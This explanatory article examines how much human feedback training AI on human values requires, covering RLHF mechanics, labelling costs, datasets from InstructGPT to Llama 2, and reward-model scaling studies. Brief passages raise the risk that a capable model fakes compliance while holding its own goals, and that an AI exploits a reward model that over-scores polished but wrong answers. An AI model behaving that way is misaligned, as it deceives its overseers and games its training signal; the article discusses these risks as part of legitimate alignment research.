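# How much human feedback would it take to teach an AI human values?

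## What is in dispute, and why could the amount of feedback decide it?

Value learning means training an AI to act on what people want by having it learn this from their judgments. Developers use it because people can seldom write down what they want precisely enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where a simple hand-written formula for success will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Value learning replaces the formula with human feedback, which is any judgment by a person that developers use to train or check an AI, such as a choice, a rating or a correction. People have to give these judgments one by one, and someone has to pay for their time.

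Researchers disagree about how much human feedback training will require. Some expect the human share of training to shrink as AI systems come to understand people better. Others expect the cost of human feedback to exceed any budget unless AI systems do most of the judging (known as AI feedback). Still others think quantity is the wrong question, because no number of judgments would make up for a method that draws the wrong lessons from them.

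### Training a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect human feedback on an AI's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and train the AI to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model takes any output and returns a number that predicts how much people would like it.

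The feedback usually consists of comparisons, in which a rater says which of two outputs is better. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper popularised the method in its present form, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. To turn such choices into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices. It works like the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has it in the form that is easiest to compute with:

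P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Suppose a chatbot has written two answers to the same question, and a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which comes to 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the total loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, so an unexpected choice of B pushes harder (0.73) than an expected choice of A (0.27).

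With many raters, the gap between the two scores settles at the value that predicts how often they choose each option. If 60 out of 100 prefer A, the loss on this pair is lowest when A's score is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above B's. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of any choice never exceeds 95%.

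A comparison answers a single either-or question, so it yields at most one bit of information. It is still useful because the reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, so adjusting them for one pair also shifts the scores of thousands of answers that no rater has seen. In the last step of RLHF, the AI produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the games and simulators.

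### What the judgments are for, and what they cost

The number of human judgments needed depends on what the AI has to learn. Narrow value learning is learning what people want in one task or a limited set of tasks. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI that understands its user wants an appointment scheduled for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, but does not try to work out what the user wants from life.

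Ambitious value learning is learning human values well enough that a very capable AI could safely optimise for them in any situation. In Christiano's version, the AI could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person had died. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, treats ambitious value learning as a way of defining good behaviour and assumes as much data and computing power as it could use. That assumption suits a question about what is possible in principle, but it leaves out how much data and computing power would be needed.

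Tasks also differ in their horizon, which is how long a task is, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need for it. A chatbot's reply has a short horizon and a software project a long one. All of this feeds into one identity:

cost = number of judgments × hours per judgment × hourly wage

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for one set of robot tasks. Their raters took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so all 700 would take less than an hour and, at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, cost under $20. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a thought experiment about training an AI to write fantasy novels, where a judge would have to read the whole book. If a novel takes ten hours to read, comparing two takes twenty, and 700 comparisons cost $280,000 at the same wage. The cost is higher because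 each comparison takes about 18,000 times as long.

People can also give more judgments when each one covers less behaviour. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. This works when a short sample is enough to show whether the behaviour is good, as it is for a running robot but rarely is for a business plan. Casper and colleagues see a similar tradeoff in chatbots, where developers on a finite budget lose some efficiency or quality if they include long conversations in their feedback data, and RLHF tends to work less well on long conversations as a result.

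Wages also affect the cost, since specialists charge more than casual raters, but they vary far less than the number of judgments and the hours each judgment takes. The dispute is therefore about how those two quantities grow as tasks get longer and harder. Because they multiply, moderate growth in both could be as expensive as very fast growth in one.

### A realistic budget of labels

Leike and colleagues put the amount of feedback first in their list of obstacles to scaling up reward models. They observe that with infinite data of the right kind, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table with an entry for every situation. No real budget could cover such a table, since even a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word sentences. They therefore ask whether a reward model can become accurate enough on the labels that people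 can produce "within a realistic budget". They answer that this depends on how well the model generalises to cases that nobody labelled, because a model that generalises better gains more from each label.

They saw reasons to expect good generalisation and reasons to doubt it. An AI that has become effective at broad real-world tasks may have had to learn concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Feedback would then only need to point to concepts the AI already has, which should take much less feedback than teaching them from nothing. But an AI may lack humans' inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make people draw similar lessons from the same few examples. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier fail, which shows how much a machine's categories can differ from a person's. If an AI lacks these biases, more labels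 might not be enough, and developers would have to change how it learns.

Their definition of success also required aligned AI systems to be no more expensive to train than others, so that nobody would have a reason to skip alignment. They set aside the question of whose preferences an AI should learn, but noted that the choice could change how much feedback it needs.

### Hilton's question

The most direct treatment of the issue is *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. Hilton asked because the amount affects how developers would collect and check the data. If training takes a great deal of human data, developers must delegate the judging to many people, and then they need ways to select raters, check their work and catch anyone who sabotages it. If it takes little, they can scrutinise every item and perhaps involve the public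 in choosing the data. One commenter's example of large-scale delegation was Google, which employed thousands of professional raters for the narrow task of evaluating its search results and trained them on a 200-page handbook that spells out what a good result is.

Much of Hilton's list concerns what an AI already knows before it receives feedback. Larger models learn more from each example than smaller ones, especially after pre-training (initial training on vast amounts of text), so the feedback needed for any given task should fall over time. As a counterargument, Hilton cited scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. For models trained from scratch, these curves have separate terms for size and data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the size term, so even an infinitely large model would need a minimum number of examples. Hilton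 conceded that these curves do not cover pre-trained models, but some minimum should exist for them too.

The need for human feedback would fall much further if the AI learned, without human labels, everything about how people would evaluate its work. A very small amount of human data could then be enough to get it to adopt that evaluation as its goal. As Hilton puts it, the instruction "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a model that understands exactly what it means. But a model that knew the evaluation in such detail could also exploit it. Withholding that knowledge would not work for long, because a clever enough model would infer most of it. Developers might therefore prefer to supervise specific tasks directly, and they would have to tell the model more about each task as the tasks become harder and more specialised.

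Hilton also thought that data quality might matter only in the last few rounds of training, which would limit how much careful judging people had to do. One argument for expecting a greater need for feedback is that reinforcement learning can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master a simple video game. But in RLHF the reward model scores nearly all of the samples and people score only a small fraction, so this argument says less about human labour than it seems to. It would be stronger if each new kind of task needed a new reward model, or if the AI kept finding flaws in the old one that people had to correct.

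### Hundreds of hours or millions

One commenter on the post proposed a target of human data "within 2 OOM of RLHF", meaning at most a hundred times what RLHF used. They then suggested a few hundred hours of feedback as a good upper limit, to keep the alignment tax low. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines that tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, including raters' pay. The commenter expected most of the learning to come from unlabelled data, and admitted to relying only on intuition.

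Hilton shared the intuition that little data would eventually be enough, but pointed out that the two targets were inconsistent. Recent uses of RLHF had already taken thousands of hours, so a hundredfold increase would mean hundreds of thousands of hours. Hilton also thought the limit could be higher, because developers would probably accept an alignment tax of more than 1% of total training costs, "essentially because people don't want to die", and this would pay for significantly more than a hundredfold increase.

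That claim requires a training run of at least $4 billion if developers start from the amount of human feedback used for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Two weeks after the post, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) put that amount at about 20,000 hours. A hundred times as much is two million hours, or $40 million at the assumed $20 an hour, which is 1% of $4 billion. For cheaper runs, developers would have to pay more than 1% or start from less feedback. They may well be willing to pay more. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, although this includes computing and researchers' time as well as raters.

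The calculation also holds the hours per judgment fixed. If longer tasks made each judgment take a hundred times as long as it did for InstructGPT, the same $40 million would buy no more judgments than InstructGPT used.

### Whether quantity is the right question

The commenter who proposed the target also rejected the post's framing. Hilton had described outer alignment, the problem of making the training signal favour the behaviour people want, as a problem of data quality. The commenter replied that one might as well call it a problem of cosmic rays, since the right cosmic rays hitting the processor would also produce an aligned AI. Unlimited perfect data might work on paper, the commenter argued, but a real solution has to work with data that people can obtain, and its designers have to plan from the start for how the AI will generalise. Hilton answered that for a general-purpose method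 such as reinforcement learning, good enough data and outer alignment are the same thing by definition, and that even a perfect scheme would fail if the people carrying it out made enough mistakes. But Hilton granted that the framing would be less useful if little data turned out to be needed.

Another reader went further and wrote, "Data doesn't specify generalization." Many different AI systems can fit the same set of judgments equally well, and some of them will behave badly in other situations. Hilton accepted that good data does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations, but treated that as a separate problem. The two problems are hard to separate when estimating how much feedback is needed, because Leike and colleagues had made the number of labels depend on generalisation. If extra judgments steadily rule out the bad systems, the objection means that more judgments are needed,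 but no number would be enough if the bad systems agree with the good ones on everything a rater could ever see.

The position paper *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment research has focused on algorithms and underrated the quality and representativeness of the feedback it uses.

A last objection in the thread was that a model capable enough to understand "be intent aligned" may already have its own goals by the time anyone gives it the instruction, and could use its understanding to fake compliance. Rewarding good behaviour from early on might build more genuine habits. Hilton replied that this roughly matched some of the intuitions behind the case for supervising specific tasks directly. The objection counts against the scheme on the list that uses the least feedback, in which people give only a handful of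 judgments at the end.

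## How much human judgment have AI systems been trained on, and what does it cost?

Published counts of human judgments rose from hundreds per task in 2017 to more than a million for one chatbot in 2023. Since 2023, spending has been better documented than counts. In the first half of 2026, a single supplier of human experts took in over $600 million, but AI developers pay people for other kinds of work besides judging an AI's outputs.

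### What developers pay people to do

Besides comparisons, developers pay for demonstrations, in which a person produces the output the AI should have given, such as a written answer.

Experts also write grading rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. Another AI can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers to the same question. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. OpenAI published it to measure AI systems, but developers can also use rubrics like these for training.

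Training environments are software in which an AI practises a task and an automatic check tests whether it succeeded. As Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, AI developers pay startups to build copies of popular programs such as Excel and Salesforce for models to learn to use. People build the environment and program the check, but nobody has to judge each attempt. A thousand dollars spent on an environment may therefore buy a lot of training without buying any human comparisons.

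### From 700 comparisons to 1.4 million

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons per Atari game and 700 for a robot task. They estimated that the human labour for a game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25. Human feedback was already the larger expense in 2017, although both sums were small.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the reward model was still gaining accuracy with each doubling of the data.

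OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of comparing two. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,207 prompts in the training set yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

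Those comparisons carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the choice of A over C adds nothing new. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 unrelated comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

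To train its chatbot Llama 2, Meta had raters write a prompt, choose between two answers and mark how much better the chosen one was (*Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches because the chatbot's answers changed during training, and a reward model trained only on old answers would score new ones less reliably. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, after finding that a few thousand careful ones gave better results than millions from outside datasets.

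The counts available for 2025 are smaller and harder to interpret. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia trained reward models on just over 40,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Other reports count training tasks with checkable answers. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) discusses two models trained on such tasks: MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, which turns plain-language questions into database queries.

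| System | What the training data contained | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots (2017) | Comparisons of short clips | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari (2017) | Comparisons of short clips | 5,500 per game |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Comparisons of summaries | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 prompts |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Demonstrations | 12,725 prompts |
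| Llama 2 (2023) | Comparisons of chatbot answers | 1,418,091 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Demonstrations | 27,540 |
| HelpSteer3 reward models (2025) | Comparisons of chatbot answers | Just over 40,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Tasks for reinforcement learning, human share unknown | About 140,000 |
| SkyRL-SQL (2025) | Annotated database questions | About 600 |

The drop after 2023 is weak evidence that developers need less human work, because the later rows describe different kinds of data. Some recent counts also include judgments made by AI. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, lists 66,000 comparisons for its helpfulness reward model, but another AI judged them.

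### Pay rates and the revenue of Mercor

Wages have risen as the work has become more specialised. The news site ForkLog reports that experienced professionals are replacing raters with a student's knowledge. At Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, about 20% of contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120. ForkLog expected rates for top experts to reach $150–250 within eighteen months.

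An expert paid $90 an hour costs 4.5 times as much as a rater paid the $20 assumed earlier, and an expert paid $250 costs 12.5 times as much. The number of comparisons grew far more, by a factor of two thousand, from one of Christiano's robot tasks to Llama 2.

The best evidence on current spending comes from Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to help train AI. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of this, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most AI products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

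Revenue was still climbing at the end of that period. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's co-chief executive Brendan Foody said annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this implies about $167 million for June, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year.

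Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be $410 million for the half-year, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Mercor expects to keep a larger share in future, forecasting that its gross margin will rise from 33% in the second quarter to 46% in 2027.

If the contractors earned $90 an hour on average, $410 million would have paid for about 4.5 million hours. That is over 200 times the 20,000 hours of human feedback used to train InstructGPT. The true average is unknown, and a lower average would mean more hours.

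Those hours cover much more than comparisons. Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* describes Mercor's contractors as both rating an AI's answers and teaching it a better approach, so the revenue comes from both judgments and demonstrations. Mercor's business now also includes environments. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on.

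### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 human data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing power used to train leading language models. They added up the estimated revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They then divided the total by the publicly reported compute costs of training six top models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

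The two totals cover different things. The labelling companies' revenue came from all their customers and from data of every kind, including data for models that were never released. The compute total covers only the final training runs of six models. It leaves out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centres, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in footnotes. A developer may run many experiments before a final run, so the estimate understates what companies spend on compute.

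Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is weaker still. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute the 88-fold rise largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so an extra $99 million from Mercor could not have multiplied total labelling costs by 88. The figure is probably an average of individual companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang do not expect such growth to continue.

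They also offer two case studies, both of which assume that each training example costs $100:

- For MiniMax-M1, 140,000 examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute.
- For SkyRL-SQL, 600 examples would cost $60,000, or about 167 times the $360 spent on compute.

The $100 figure could be far too high and human data would still cost more than compute, as it does at any price above $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. The more serious doubt is whether people produced the examples. Zhu and Kang say their MiniMax figure applies only if humans labelled the data, and another AI may have generated some of it. Both compute figures also leave out the cost of pre-training the models that the developers started from.

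A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems and gives the opposite result. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and training environments together. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts the company's forecast for training costs that year at over $9 billion. Human data and environments would therefore cost about a ninth as much as training. Both figures are projections, but they cover the same company and year, and the training figure is not limited to the final runs of released models. They are a better guide to what a leading developer pays than the ratio of 3.1.

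Anthropic's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern. In the prospectus it filed in October for its stock-market listing, the company reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers over those six months equals about 7% of that amount. The percentage would be higher against training compute alone, because Anthropic also uses compute to serve its customers, and Mercor is only one of several suppliers of human data.

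Compute spending is also growing quickly. It reached $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The $567 billion is the upper end of what Anthropic has committed to spend on future compute and infrastructure. Spending on environments is large by the standards of human data but modest beside these amounts. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025.

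### What these budgets could buy

Leading developers can afford far more human feedback than InstructGPT used. Hilton discussed a hundredfold increase, to two million hours. At $90 an hour, that would cost $180 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in six months. Mercor's contractors may have worked more than twice that many hours in the first half of 2026, though they split that time among several AI developers and many kinds of work.

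Whether two million hours is a lot depends on what people have to judge. It would be enough for 1.8 billion comparisons at Christiano's four seconds each, but only 100,000 at twenty hours per pair of novels, which is less than a tenth of the number Meta collected for Llama 2.

None of the spending figures separates teaching values from teaching skills. An AI mostly learns law when a lawyer corrects a contract clause, but it learns something about what people value when a rater prefers an honest answer to a flattering one. A single comparison can also teach both, because a rater may like an answer for its accuracy and its tact. An invoice from Mercor would look the same in each case. Meta came closer to separating the two with Llama 2, for which it collected comparisons on helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model on each. But helpfulness still combines skills and values,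 since a helpful answer has to be competent and suited to what the person wants.

Much of the recent demand for human data seems to be for teaching AI skills. Mercor's experts work in fields such as law, medicine and software, and the environments that developers buy teach models to use office programs. Mercor also sells its services to other businesses, building tests based on each company's own standards. It forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more from AI startups and large corporations than from the makers of foundation models. The market for human data could therefore keep growing even if developers spent nothing more on teaching AI what people value.

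## How does a reward model improve as comparisons are added?

More comparisons make a reward model better at predicting what people prefer, but with diminishing returns. In two measurements, from 2020 and 2022, each doubling of the data raised its accuracy by about one percentage point. Later studies found much larger gains on one dataset and none on some tests.

### How to read a data-scaling curve

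To draw a data-scaling curve, researchers train copies of a model on different numbers of comparisons, such as 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. They then test each copy on comparisons held out of its training. The horizontal axis shows the number of training comparisons on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling covers the same distance, and the vertical axis shows accuracy or loss.

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing gets 50%. Loss is the measure that training lowers, here averaged over the held-out pairs. A model that gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being chosen has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Loss reflects smaller changes than accuracy does, because it moves whenever the model's confidence changes, while accuracy moves only when two scores change order.

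Researchers often fit one of two formulas to the results. A logarithmic law has the form

accuracy = a + k × log₂(D)

where D is the number of comparisons and a and k are constants that fit the data. Each doubling adds k, whether it takes the total from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, the result is a straight line. The law has to break down at some point, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

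A power law has the form

loss = floor + c × D^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Each doubling of the data shrinks the loss above the floor by the same proportion, multiplying it by 2^(−b). If b is 0.1, a doubling removes about 7% of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes ten doublings (1,024 times the data). If b is 0.5, halving it takes two doublings. A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted from the loss.

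Over two or three doublings the two laws can look almost identical. They give very different forecasts for a dataset a thousand times larger.

### About one point per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Using eight times as many comparisons, which is three doublings, therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points.

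Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar trend in conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. This formula roughly fitted the results:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithms. If they are natural, as they usually are in machine learning, doubling the number of comparisons adds 1.0 point of accuracy and doubling the model's size adds 0.5. The base greatly affects forecasts. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reaching 80% accuracy would take about 22 million comparisons with natural logarithms and about 23 billion with base-ten logarithms.

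The formula also did not fit other data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the Reddit summaries, performance changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the results. They suspected this was related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries.

If accuracy rises one point per doubling, ten more points take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the data. The 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries would become 66 million. If the original labelling took as few as 2,000 hours, a thousand times as much would take two million hours and cost about $40 million at the $20 an hour assumed earlier. Hilton's hundredfold increase over InstructGPT would cost the same, and a leading developer could afford it. Another ten points would cost a thousand times as much, or $40 billion, which no developer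 would pay for a reward model that judges summaries. But this forecast assumes that a slope measured over three doublings holds for twenty.

The accuracy gained from each doubling of the data also varies a lot between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, depending on the model. At those rates, a ten-point gain would take between 4 and 18 times the data, instead of a thousand times.

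In the same experiments, larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. They may have learned most of what they could from a smaller sample, which would fit Hilton's expectation that larger models need fewer examples. A developer can also improve accuracy by using a larger model instead of collecting more labels. At 1.8 points per doubling of model size, a ten-point gain would require a model about 47 times as large.

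Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained reward models of several sizes as they collected human comparisons for Llama 2. Accuracy was still improving when they reached 1.4 million comparisons.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Few developers can pay for enough comparisons to draw a much longer curve. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes that people had already cast for free on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. The researchers paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, more than 200 times as many as in the Reddit summaries dataset. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on these pairs, showing each pair to a model only once.

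They trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and chose StackExchange, whose model best predicted preferences elsewhere. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general tests as one trained on all its boards, so some of what people like in an answer seems to carry over from one subject to another.

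The main experiment tested the models on comparisons from outside the forums, and the results depended on the kind of test.

Some test pairs contained an answer that looked good but was off the point or had a factual error planted in it. Loss on these pairs fell as a power law for every size of model. This is encouraging for RLHF, because an AI in training can learn to exploit a reward model that gives high scores to polished but wrong answers.

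Other pairs had an objectively right answer, such as a working program or the correct solution to a math problem. For these pairs, whether more data helped depended on the model's size. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some of the harder tests. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six.

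The third group tested subjective preferences. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, labelled one set. Trained annotators labelled another, HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 labelled a third. On all three, loss soon stopped falling as the forum data grew, and in some cases it rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Taken at face value, this is bad news for value learning, because more data and larger models helped with errors and facts but not with preferences, which only people can supply.

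The largest model's loss on the training data dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

### Do style preferences explain the flat curve?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests partly reward style. People often prefer longer answers with more headings, lists and bold type. A half-trained reward model relies on these features even more than people do, because they are easy to detect. Early in training, the models got 82% of forum pairs right when users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More training raised the 57% and left the 82% roughly unchanged.

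As the models relied less on length, they agreed less with raters who favoured long answers. A reward model could therefore get better at judging content but score no better, or even worse, on a test that rewards long answers.

The researchers tested this idea by adjusting for style. They fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from the gap between the reward model's scores and from differences in length and formatting. Because the formula accounted for the raters' taste in style, the reward model was no longer penalized for not matching it.

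The adjustment explained some of the result. Its effect was large on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and grew with more training and larger models, as expected if the explanation is right. The largest model now did better than the 7-billion-parameter model, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it still did slightly worse. But more training data still did not improve performance, which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

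Their explanation fits HelpSteer2 less well. Its annotators worked under strict quality control, and adjusting for style hardly changed the results. If style were the main reason for the flat curve, the curve on HelpSteer2 should have fallen from the start, but it did not.

A simpler possibility is that forum users and chatbot users want different things. Someone who votes on a programming answer may care most about whether the code works, while someone who votes on a chatbot's reply may also care about its tone or how much it explains. The adjustment covered only length and formatting, so it could not correct for differences like these. More forum votes would then help the models predict what forum users prefer, but not necessarily what chatbot users prefer. The models did keep getting better at predicting held-out forum votes as the data grew.

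Results also depended on the test in an experiment where reward models picked the best of 256 answers and another AI judged their picks. On Arena Hard, which instructs the judge to value concise answers, the picks kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, the largest model did best after only 600,000. The two tests differ in other ways too, but using AlpacaEval alone would have made more than nine-tenths of the data seem useless.

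### What the forum votes added to smaller datasets

Training on the forum data before other data helped with subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, their models on three smaller datasets of comparisons, and did the same with ordinary Qwen models that had not been trained on the forum votes. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models, adjusted for style, first without and then with the forum votes.

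| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes | Mathematics | Flawed answers (OffsetBias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

The forum votes helped most when there was little other data. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes, adding the forum votes raised the score by 1.9 points for the model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons and by 0.8 points for the one fine-tuned on 800,000. The model given the forum votes and 7,000 comparisons did better on this test than a model given 100,000 comparisons and no forum votes. With the forum votes, the largest model did slightly better on some safety tests and slightly worse on others.

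Most of the improvement came from the first 5 million forum pairs. After that, accuracy on questions with right answers kept rising fairly steadily, while the subjective scores went up and down. Alibaba also used the method in its own RLHF training, where it raised scores on internal tests by one to eight points.

Wang and colleagues describe all three fine-tuning datasets as human preferences, but at least one of them, UltraFeedback, is not. Shen and colleagues cite it as a dataset in which AI produced both the answers and the rankings. The row for 100,000 comparisons therefore shows the result of combining forum votes with AI feedback.

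The table also gives a rough idea of how much the extra fine-tuning data helped by itself. Without the forum votes, going from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes by 3.4 points. That is nearly seven doublings, so each added about half a point. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so this measurement is weaker than one from a single dataset.

The fine-tuning results also show that the models could still get better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes after more forum data had stopped helping and the curve had flattened. After 800,000 forum pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted about 63% of the votes. A model of the same size trained on all the forum data and then on the RLHFlow dataset predicted 66%, without any adjustment for style.

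### The ceiling set by disagreement

A reward model cannot predict every judgment, because people disagree. In the Reddit summaries dataset, two raters who saw the same pair chose the same summary 72% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed these agreement rates, because the model can predict what most raters would choose. Suppose five out of six raters prefer the same answer on every pair. Two random raters would then agree 72% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 83% of the time. Its loss could not fall below 0.45, which would be the floor in the power law.

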